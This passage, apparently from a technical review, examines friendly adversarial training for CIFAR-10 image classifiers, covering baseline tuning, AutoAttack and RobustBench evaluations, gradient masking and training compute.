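| Learning-rate cuts at epochs | 100, 150 | 60, 90, 110 | 75 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Extra steps $\tau$ | Full attack | 0, rising to 2 | Full attack | 0, rising to 3 |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Training mode | Evaluation mode | Evaluation mode | Evaluation mode |

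The batch normalisation mode could explain much of FAT's gain over the standard baseline. Pang's team trained six architectures with standard adversarial training and changed only this setting. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed accuracy under PGD-10 by at most 0.6 points. On a 34-layer wide network, the clean gain was 1.3 points. FAT's reported gain of two points has the same pattern. The milder attack may have contributed less than one of those two points, although the six networks also used a different weight decay.

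The TRADES comparison does not have this problem, and it may understate how well the friendly version performs. The TRADES run stopped one epoch after the learning rate cut, when robustness is usually near its peak. The friendly run continued for ten epochs after the cut, which left more time for robust overfitting.

Zhang's team also tested the released TRADES network themselves, this time starting the attacks from a random point. TRADES scored 57.18% under PGD-20 and the friendly version 56.65%, so the gap hardly changed. But under a single-step attack, the random start raised both methods' accuracy almost six points above the main results. That increase is several times the differences between the methods, so a mismatch in testing can matter as much as one in training.

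Some rows of the main results change the training radius as well as the attack. At 16/255, FAT nearly matched the standard baseline's clean accuracy and was four points more robust. This would be strong evidence for FAT if the baseline were a good one.

### How much a training recipe is worth

Pang and colleagues listed the settings that 21 adversarial training methods, including FAT, used on CIFAR-10. The runs lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images and initial learning rates of up to 0.3. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

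Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, much as a ridge penalty does. It seems a minor detail, but it had a large effect when Pang's team varied it in standard adversarial training of a 34-layer wide network:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

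Accuracy under PGD-10 rose by more than seven points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Networks with a smaller weight decay learned faster and overfitted sooner, so the team also tried cutting the learning rate early, before the decline began. These networks were still less robust than the one with a weight decay of 0.0005.

FAT and its baselines all used a weight decay of 0.0002, so this setting does not directly favour either side, but it does mean that the networks compared were poorly tuned. FAT's milder attack also weakens the implicit penalty in adversarial training, so its best weight decay may differ from that of the standard method. Ideally, researchers would tune each method separately, with equal effort.

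Standard adversarial training has improved greatly without weakening the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, a 34-layer wide network reached 86.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% under PGD-20, or 87.02% and 57.50% with weight averaging. The baseline in FAT's results had about the same clean accuracy but only 45.80% under PGD-20. FAT might gain from the same improvements, so this does not prove that standard training is better. But FAT's four-point lead at 16/255 no longer matters much, since training the baseline better gains two or three times as much.

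Pang's team retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 and got 85.49% clean accuracy and 53.94% under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. The friendly network on AutoAttack's public ranking had 84.52% and 53.51%. TRADES with the full attack was slightly ahead on both measures after a change unrelated to the attack.

In another example, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of their baseline by 1.4 points, while replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES raised it by 1.1. When they trained the baseline ten times, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for clean accuracy and 0.23 for robust accuracy. In a setting as noisy as theirs, a gain in clean accuracy of one or two points between single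 runs could be chance.

Papers report different results for nominally the same baseline. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, Pang and colleagues report 48.51%, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* reports 49.30% with weight averaging. A new method that scored 48% would beat only the first of these baselines.

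In their 2026 paper, Wang's team retrained standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and Cons-AT in a single code base, but still copied the results of nine other methods from earlier publications. They acknowledge that this comparison is not completely fair, because many of those methods include extra techniques such as weight averaging. Their test of RAAT added to ReBAT was a closer comparison.

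### The controlled test

Pang and colleagues also tested FAT's stopping rule directly. They trained a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer wide network for 110 epochs at 8/255, with ten attack steps of 2/255, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10. The friendly runs added FAT's early stop and raised $\tau$ by one at each of two epochs. The rows of this table are named after those two epochs.

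| Network | Attack in training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| | Friendly, 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| | Friendly, 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| | Friendly, 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| Wide network | Full | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| | Friendly, 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| | Friendly, 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
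| | Friendly, 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

Friendly training still raised clean accuracy, by 3.2 to 4.0 points on the ResNet-18 and 2.2 to 2.7 on the wide network, at least as much as in FAT's own results. The PGD-10 score fell by about one point at most, but under AutoAttack all six friendly networks lost between 1.9 and 2.8 points. Pang's team don't report the spread for these runs, but when they trained TRADES five times, its AutoAttack score varied by only 0.1 points. Losses this large on all six networks are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

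The wide network gained less clean accuracy than the ResNet-18 for about the same loss of robustness. RAAT's gains in clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets were also smaller in the wide network.

The schedule for $\tau$ made some difference. Raising $\tau$ at epochs 40 and 70 gave the best AutoAttack score on both networks. That schedule allowed two extra steps for the last 40 epochs, while the others allowed them only for the last ten.

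Pang's team also tried another way of starting with a mild attack, keeping it full-length but increasing its radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Clean accuracy rose by less than 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and by at most 0.7 on the wide network, and AutoAttack scores fell by at most half a point. A short warm-up therefore doesn't reproduce FAT's effect at this radius. FAT's gain in clean accuracy seems to come from keeping the attack mild for most of the run, which weakens the case for FAT as a curriculum.

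The test is only a partial trial of FAT. It used a training recipe from work on standard adversarial training, and it did not include the larger radius of 16/255 or more than two extra steps.

With the TRADES loss, the friendly attack did not reduce robustness in the same way. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.41% to 82.96% and changed its AutoAttack score from 49.63% to 49.83%. The AutoAttack change is smaller than the standard error, so robustness stayed about the same. The clean gain was about a third of the 1.7 points in FAT's headline result, which used a larger network. TRADES already trains on the clean picture, so a milder attack may improve clean accuracy less.

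### A better trade-off or another point on the same curve?

Most robust training methods have a setting that trades robustness for clean accuracy, such as the radius in standard adversarial training or the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. Training a network at each value of the setting and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy gives a curve. FAT improves the trade-off only if it reaches a point above this curve, since points on the curve can already be reached by changing the existing setting.

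A single combined score can't settle whether FAT's gains remain, because the result can depend on which score is used. Wang and colleagues use two, the ordinary mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy and the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower accuracy. For the first friendly ResNet-18 in the controlled test, the ordinary mean rises from 65.5 to 66.6, but the harmonic mean falls from 61.1 to 60.6.

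A rough alternative is to compare how many points of clean accuracy various changes gained for each point of robust accuracy they lost, as shown in the next table. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack or, for Gowal and colleagues, from a similar set of strong attacks.

| Change | Network | Clean gain | Robust loss | Clean points per robust point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly attack | ResNet-18 | 3.15 to 4.04 | 1.91 to 2.55 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
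| Friendly attack | 34-layer wide | 2.18 to 2.74 | 2.00 to 2.75 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Full attack that ignores the label | 28-layer wide | 3.36 | 2.27 | 1.5 |
| Radius reduced from 9.6/255 to 8/255 | 28-layer wide | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| ARoW, penalty weight halved | ResNet-18 | 2.77 | 1.67 | 1.7 |

ARoW, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, is a variant of TRADES that regularises vulnerable images more strongly. Halving its penalty weight from 5 to 2.5 raised clean accuracy, and it lost about as much robustness per point gained as friendly training did on the same architecture. On wide networks, the friendly attack lost at least as much robustness per point of clean accuracy gained as the alternatives did.

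Gowal's team kept all ten PGD steps but used the label-free attack from TRADES, then trained on the altered images with ordinary cross-entropy. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%, and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. This change is much like FAT's, even though the attack doesn't check for the first mistake.

This may be because the attack is also milder on some pictures. If the model gets a picture wrong, an attack that moves the prediction away from its current answer may make the correct label more likely. The attack would then be friendly to misclassified pictures, as FAT is with $\tau=0$. That would suggest the gain depends on milder examples in general and not on the stopping rule.

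These trade-offs are only a rough guide, because they come from different training recipes and starting points. The trade-off is also not constant, so a method that starts with higher clean accuracy may have to give up more to gain the next point.

### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

A proper control would be to train the standard method at several radii below 8/255 with the same recipe as FAT, test every network at 8/255, and use AutoAttack to compare FAT with the standard network that has the same clean accuracy. For TRADES, the equivalent is to lower $\beta$ until clean accuracy matches that of the friendly version. The radius or $\beta$ should be chosen on a validation set, and both methods need several runs and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

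The required change in radius is not large. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 82.26% clean accuracy at a training radius of 8/255, 85.13% at 6/255 and 88.30% at 4/255. If standard training responds similarly, a radius between 5/255 and 6/255 would match the clean gain that FAT had in the controlled test on the same architecture. (The robust accuracies given with these figures appear to come from tests at each network's own training radius, so they can't complete the comparison.)

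Gowal and colleagues did vary the radius of standard training, but only upwards. They trained a 28-layer wide network and tested it at 8/255:

| Method | Training radius | Clean | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Standard | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| Standard | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |

At a radius of 8/255, TRADES looks 1.1 points more robust than standard adversarial training. Increasing the radius for standard adversarial training by a fifth reduces that lead to 0.1 points and leaves standard adversarial training with slightly higher clean accuracy. With 500,000 extra images, the larger radius closes only about a third of the gap. The experiment shows why one should tune the radius before crediting a new method with an improvement. It does not include the smaller radii needed to test FAT, and clean accuracy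 does not fall steadily as the radius grows, probably because of noise.

Zhang and colleagues also began their CIFAR-10 sweep at a radius of about 8/255. On SVHN they began at 0.01, below the test radius of 4/255 (about 0.016), so that experiment does include standard networks trained with a reduced radius. But they plotted accuracy against the radius instead of robust accuracy against clean accuracy, so it's hard to see which method is more robust at equal clean accuracy.

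A rough comparison using their TRADES results favours the friendly attack. With $\beta=1$, the friendly version had 1.3 points more clean accuracy and 0.6 points more accuracy under PGD-20. With $\beta=6$, its clean accuracy lies between those of the two TRADES networks. Linear interpolation between those networks gives 53.2% under PGD-20 at that clean accuracy, and the friendly network had 55.98%. The true curve probably lies above the straight line, so part of this lead may be an artefact of the interpolation. A TRADES network with $\beta$ around 3 would show how much. The training recipes also differed, and the comparison relies on PGD-20, which showed little of FAT's loss of robustness in the controlled test.

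Finding out which part of FAT produces its gains would take further experiments. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, show how to design them, using two methods that enlarge margins as MMA does. They start from the simpler method and add the parts of the more complex one step by step, leaving out the weight averaging and 10 million synthetic pictures that had helped the complex method in its original tests. They did not test FAT, but a similar study could separate the effect of its early stop from the effects of the rising $\tau$, the batch normalisation mode and the near-absence of an attack on misclassified pictures.

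*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* comes closest to a comparison at equal clean accuracy. It reports ResNet-18 results for ARoW at several penalty weights and for ARoW with a friendly attack.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW, weight 5 | 82.53% | 55.08% | 51.33% |
| ARoW, weight 3 | 84.65% | 54.23% | 50.11% |
| ARoW, weight 2.5 | 85.30% | 53.80% | 49.66% |
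| ARoW with a friendly attack | 86.21% | 53.37% | 50.07% |

The friendly version has 0.9 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than the network with the lowest penalty weight. Extending the trend of the other three rows to the friendly version's 86.21% clean accuracy gives about 49.1% under AutoAttack, which is about one point below the friendly version's result. If the runs share the other settings, such as label smoothing and weight averaging, this is evidence that a friendly attack can slightly improve the trade-off, rather than only exchange robustness for clean accuracy. The lead is small compared with the effect of weight decay, and it comes from a single architecture and dataset.

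## Do the robustness claims survive stronger attacks?

On a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, the entry for friendly adversarial training (FAT) scores about the same as TRADES and a network trained well with standard adversarial training. Other methods that limit the training attack did worse, and one scored 23 points below the robust accuracy reported in its paper. The usual PGD tests missed most of that drop because they follow the same gradient as the training attack.

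### Why a short PGD test can flatter a model

A mistake found by an attack proves that the picture is vulnerable, but an attack can also miss mistakes that exist. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats every robust accuracy measured with an attack as an upper bound. How close that bound is to the true robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches.

FAT's standard test is almost the same as its training attack. In the code for *Friendly Adversarial Training*, the training attack takes up to ten steps of 0.007, and the PGD-20 test takes twenty steps of about 0.008. Both start from a random point, stay within 0.031 of the image and follow the gradient of the cross-entropy. A network can therefore do well on the test by learning to defeat this particular search, even if it still misclassifies other points within that distance. Standard adversarial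 training has the same weakness. Stopping at the first mistake may make it worse, because the network then trains on fewer of the mistakes that a longer search would reach.

Adding steps to the PGD attack lowers accuracy only slightly. The basic FAT network trained at 8/255 had 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.31% under PGD-100. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss stops rising after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

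The choice of loss matters much more than how the step size is set. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The best version with a fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84% when it maximised the cross-entropy, and to 50.42% when it maximised the C&W loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. Keeping the cross-entropy but choosing the step size automatically reduced the average only to 54.00%.

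Cross-entropy can fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient is zero or misleading although the ball contains mistakes. A network first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The attack lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its strongest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. Multiplying all ten logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, so every scaled version of the network makes exactly the same mistakes. But the scale changes the gradient:

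| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | Share of the upward push that goes to the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% after rounding | None, because the gradient is zero |

At the original scale, most of the push goes to eight classes that are far from winning. At ten times the scale, nearly all of it goes to the one class that could overtake the correct one. At a thousand times, the rival's probability is too small for the computer to store, and PGD has no direction to follow. (Small gradients are harmless by themselves, because PGD uses only their signs.)

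Croce and Hein demonstrated the vanishing gradient on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. The network kept 79.67% accuracy against their automatic version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% against AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a large constant made ordinary PGD effective again.

### The logit-scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, used this dependence on scale to test GAIRAT, which gives more weight to pictures near the decision boundary. They multiplied the logits by constants from 0.01 to 100 before computing the attack's gradient. The constant affects only the search for altered pictures, which the network then classifies as usual.

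GAIRAT was retrained on CIFAR-10 alone because the promoted version also used extra images. The table gives accuracy on wide networks with 32 layers. The unscaled figures come from the GAIRAT paper, and PGD+ is that paper's stronger attack.

| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
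| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT lost almost ten points under PGD-20 and was then less robust than either of the other methods. PGD with 200 very small steps had not revealed this weakness.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to the return of vanished gradients and cite Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, whereas Hitaj's team multiplied them, so the two networks seem to have opposite problems. GAIRAT looks more like the first row of the example, where the probabilities are so even that the attack spreads its effort over classes that cannot win. This would make sense if GAIRAT's tiny weights on safe pictures do little to make the network confident about them.

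For both FAT and standard training, the attack worked best at the ordinary scale, so FAT's ordinary PGD score is not inflated in the way GAIRAT's was. FAT scores much higher at ten times the scale, probably because its logits are already far apart and multiplying them makes many gradients vanish. PGD+ does no better than PGD-20 at that scale despite its extra attempts, which fits this explanation. The higher score does not mean that FAT is more robust, because an attacker would use the ordinary scale.

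The test covers only one way an attack can fail. Its attack still uses the cross-entropy loss and does not target particular wrong classes. In the controlled test by Pang and colleagues, only AutoAttack clearly revealed FAT's loss of robustness, so FAT must have some weakness that this kind of PGD misses.

### What AutoAttack's four parts catch

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. It doesn't need tuning for each new network, which removes a common source of weak evaluations.

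**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. This finds model errors that PGD misses because of a badly chosen step size.

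**Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. In the example above it is −0.2 at every scale, because the same constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction. The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen one and adjusts the denominator to match. It tries nine target classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means every possible wrong answer.

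**Targeted FAB** searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose a given wrong class, rather than maximising the loss within the ball. The attack succeeds if that change is no larger than $\epsilon$. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the wrong one as a flat surface and moves towards it. It can work on networks where cross-entropy PGD fails, but it still needs usable gradients.

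**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to a picture and keeps those that help, judging by the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per picture. It is usually the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it works on networks whose gradients are useless. On one such network, none of the three gradient attacks got accuracy below 32%, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44%. Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack from 30 random starts and reduced the network's accuracy to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under standard AutoAttack. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three.

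Croce and Hein ran the four attacks separately on networks from 35 papers. Five of these networks are relevant here. "Early-stopped PGD-AT" is Rice and colleagues' network from its best epoch, and "Sensible" is Kim and Wang's.

| Network | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD-AT | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
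| Early-stopped PGD-AT | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Sensible | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |

The sensible network looks slightly more robust than TRADES under the cross-entropy attack alone and is much more accurate on clean pictures, but it is almost 19 points less robust under all four attacks. Square Attack did not reveal the problem either, so researchers could run both a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack and still report over 56% robust accuracy.

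MMA trains on examples at the decision boundary, and its accuracy fell to about 42% only when attacks targeted each wrong class in turn. Untargeted APGD-DLR left accuracy at 50.26%, about the same as cross-entropy, so changing the loss was not enough. A test that rescales the logits would probably have missed this weakness.

AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks, by more than ten points for 13 of them. Most of these networks' training methods do not use friendly attacks, so overstated robustness is a problem throughout the field.

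### Friendly methods on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy at a radius of 8/255. The next table shows seven entries as of April 2026. Its last column gives the robust accuracy that each method's authors had reported, taken from *AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code. In the network names, 34-10 means 34 layers and ten times the basic width.

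| Method | Wide network | Clean | AutoAttack | Authors' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | 34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% | 54.36% |
| Early-stopped PGD-AT | 34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 58% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| ATES | 34-10 | 86.84% | 50.72% | 50.72% |
| Original PGD-AT | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| MMA | 28-4 | 84.36% | 41.44% | 47.18% |
| Sensible | 34-10 | 91.51% | 34.22% | 57.23% |

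None of the seven used extra training images, but the early-stopped network is twice as wide as FAT's, and MMA's is much narrower. RobustBench tested TRADES at a radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. TRADES loses roughly four points of accuracy for each 1/255 of radius, so testing at the full radius would probably take off another 0.4 points. The papers' own figures also come from different attacks, and some cover only part of the test set.

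The FAT entry on RobustBench is almost certainly FAT for TRADES trained at 16/255, although the leaderboard does not identify the version. The architecture is the same, and the 54.36% in the last column is exactly the C&W score that Zhang and colleagues reported for that version. Its clean accuracy in their paper was 84.39%, close to the 84.52% on the leaderboard.

The entry therefore tests neither the basic method nor a friendly attack at the usual radius. It differs from the TRADES entry in both the stopping rule and the training radius, and a larger radius alone can raise robustness a little, as it did in Gowal and colleagues' tests.

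With that limit in mind, the result is moderately good for FAT. The same version scored 57.12% under PGD-20 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so AutoAttack lowered its score by 3.6 points. TRADES fell by about the same amount, from 56.61% to 53.08%. On this evidence, PGD scores are no more misleading for TRADES with a friendly attack than for TRADES alone.

But the comparison shows no gain for FAT in either robust or clean accuracy. The top three entries in the table have robust accuracies within about half a point of each other, which is the sampling error of each figure with 10,000 test images. FAT also has the lowest clean accuracy of the three. The original paper had presented this version as reaching state-of-the-art robustness.

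The two entries for standard adversarial training differ by more than nine points in robustness, and the more robust one is 1.8 points less accurate on clean images. Both use the same loss and the same kind of attack. The wider network explains some of the gap, and stopping training before robust overfitting begins probably explains much of the rest. A method that looks nine points better than "PGD-AT" may therefore be ahead only because it was compared with an old baseline.

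### Which mild-attack methods lost the most

ATES limits how far a wrong class's score may exceed the correct class's during the training attack. Its reported robustness did not drop because it was already measured with AutoAttack. Compared with TRADES on the same architecture, ATES has 1.9 points more clean accuracy and 2.4 points less robustness. This looks like an ordinary trade-off, so a mild training attack does not have to produce a network that only seems robust.

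MMA lost 5.7 points. Its small network may explain why it ranks below TRADES, but not why its score fell, because both scores come from the same network. Croce and Hein's results suggest that the clean loss Ding and colleagues added did not fully keep PGD effective.

Sensible adversarial learning lost 23 points. The leaderboard lists an early version from 2019, and Kim and Wang published a revised version in 2022 with a slightly lower clean accuracy of 90.96%. The revised version kept 49.14% accuracy against PGD-100 with five random starts. Kim and Wang also plotted the loss on 100 images and found that 100 steps were enough for PGD to converge.

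That check confirms only that PGD can no longer raise the cross-entropy, so an attack with another loss might still find mistakes. The 2019 network in effect passed a similar test, since its accuracy under Croce and Hein's automatic PGD on the cross-entropy was 56.64%, very close to the published 57.23%. In Kim and Wang's plots, going from five random starts to twenty lowered the worst-case accuracy by about two more points, so even the cross-entropy search had missed some mistakes.

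One of their other attacks, DeepFool, clearly failed. It looks for the nearest decision boundary, but it left all five networks they compared within about one point of their clean accuracy. MMA scored 89.60% under attack, higher than its 88.59% on clean pictures. This is a sign that the attack is not working, so the result provides no evidence of robustness.

MART's robust accuracy also fell, from 65.04% to 56.29%, on a network trained with extra images. RobustBench has no AutoAttack score for the friendly version of MART.

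GAIRAT's entry shows why extra training data matters when reading the leaderboard. Its robust accuracy of 59.64% is six points above FAT's, but GAIRAT used extra training images and RobustBench tested it at 7.9/255. A 2019 network with the same architecture, also trained with extra images, has 59.53% robust accuracy at the full 8/255 and slightly higher clean accuracy. GAIRAT's 0.1-point lead over that network is probably smaller than the gain from being tested at the smaller radius.

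### How far ahead the current leaders are

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The FAT entry ranked 64th, nine points lower on clean images and twenty points lower under attack. The top entry's network has 94 layers and sixteen times the basic width, and it was trained with 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

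Such large differences in size and data make this a poor test of FAT's stopping rule. A fairer comparison is with other 34-10 networks trained without extra or synthetic images. The most robust of these on the leaderboard has 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.32% clean accuracy. Another, from a 2022 paper on data augmentation, has 57.81% under AutoAttack and 88.71% clean accuracy, more than four points above FAT on both measures. FAT's 2020 result is well behind later work even among networks of the same size.

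AutoAttack has become easier to beat since 2020. MeanSparse, which adds a component to the leading network after training, raised that network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel used for the most robust model. A further attack, which replaces the added component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, cut this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the 71.07% of the network it started from.

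RobustBench therefore ranks each entry by its lowest accuracy under any known attack. It also excludes some kinds of network that automatic attacks handle badly, such as those that behave randomly or have zero gradients by design. FAT's lowest known accuracy is still its AutoAttack score of 53.51%. That score may be accurate, or few people may have tried to design an attack specifically for a network so far down the list.

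None of the descriptions of the top ten RobustBench entries mentions a friendly attack. They list synthetic images, new architectures and losses, combinations of networks and the MeanSparse component. RobustBench does not record the training attack, so some entries may still have used a weakened one. When the list had 63 entries, Croce and colleagues described the best ones as variants of PGD adversarial training with improvements such as extra data, stopping the run early and weight averaging.

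Even if the leading models were all trained with full-strength attacks, that would not show that friendly attacks are useless at their scale. Testing this would require training the same large network once with each kind of attack.

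## Which method does better for the same compute?

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses fewer attack steps than standard adversarial training, but shortening the standard attack also saves steps. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods now come within about half a percentage point of full PGD training in accuracy under AutoAttack, and take about 40% of the time. There appears to be no published comparison of FAT with these single-step methods at equal compute, so it is unclear which does better.

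### Ways to count the cost

A gradient pass runs an image forward through the network and a gradient back. An attack with $K$ steps takes $K$ passes and the parameter update takes one more, so PGD-10 needs 11 passes per image, while ordinary training needs one.

Passes are an imperfect guide to running time, partly because an update has to compute gradients for all the parameters and an attack step doesn't. Johnson and Rim timed PGD training on handwritten digits and found that an epoch with $K$ attack steps took about $5.4 + 2.65K$ seconds. Each attack step therefore adds about half the time of an epoch without an attack, and PGD-10 takes about six times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the factor at nine for the ten-step attacks usual on CIFAR-10.

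The unit used to measure compute can change which method wins. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each, using the same recipe for 100 epochs. The table gives averages over three runs. All the methods shown use a single attack step, except free adversarial training and the methods in the two PGD rows.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
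|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |
| PGD, without it | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 48 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 38.33% | 35 min |
| Free adversarial training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
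| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |

When trained for the same number of epochs, GradAlign is 0.2 points more robust than N-FGSM, but it takes almost three times as long. Memory use can matter too. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET and another single-step method, FGSM-PGI, reached similar robustness in about the same time, but FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory and LIET needed 4.6 GB.

The choice of PGD baseline again makes a large difference. Pan and Yao used weight averaging for all the fast methods, so the fair comparison is with the first row. If compared with the second row, even N-FGSM would seem to beat PGD by more than three points.

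The benchmark measures how much compute 100 epochs take, not what each method can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Someone who trains with LIET could use the 74 minutes saved to train a larger network or to train for longer. This difference can matter a lot. AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy became a large loss when it was limited to the compute used by ordinary training.

The compute used for tuning is the easiest to overlook. If a FAT update takes five passes, trying all four values that Zhang and colleagues recommend for $\tau$ takes 20 passes for every 11 in a single standard run of the same length. Standard training also has a radius to tune, so a fair comparison has to count the trial runs for both methods.

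### How many passes FAT saves

Zhang and colleagues counted the attack's backward passes while training three networks for 100 epochs with FAT and with its TRADES version. The average number per image rose during training, with small jumps at the learning-rate cuts, but it stayed below $K$ and was lower for smaller $\tau$.

Suppose FAT averages four attack steps where standard adversarial training takes ten. Each FAT update then takes 5 passes instead of 11, so 110 passes per picture allow 10 epochs of standard adversarial training or 22 of FAT. By Johnson and Rim's timing formula, the same reduction in steps would allow about 20 epochs of FAT, because the update itself takes as long as before.

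An average of four steps is probably too low for a network that is learning well. A picture that the network still classifies correctly throughout the attack uses all ten steps, so the average is at least ten times the share of such pictures in the training set. Once that share reaches half, the average is at least five. If the other half need two steps each, the average is six, an update takes 7 passes, and the compute for 10 epochs of standard adversarial training is enough for about 16 epochs of FAT. Raising $\tau$ to 2 adds up to two steps for each picture in the second half, which reduces the 16 epochs to about 14. FAT therefore saves the most compute early in training and on networks that resist few attacks.

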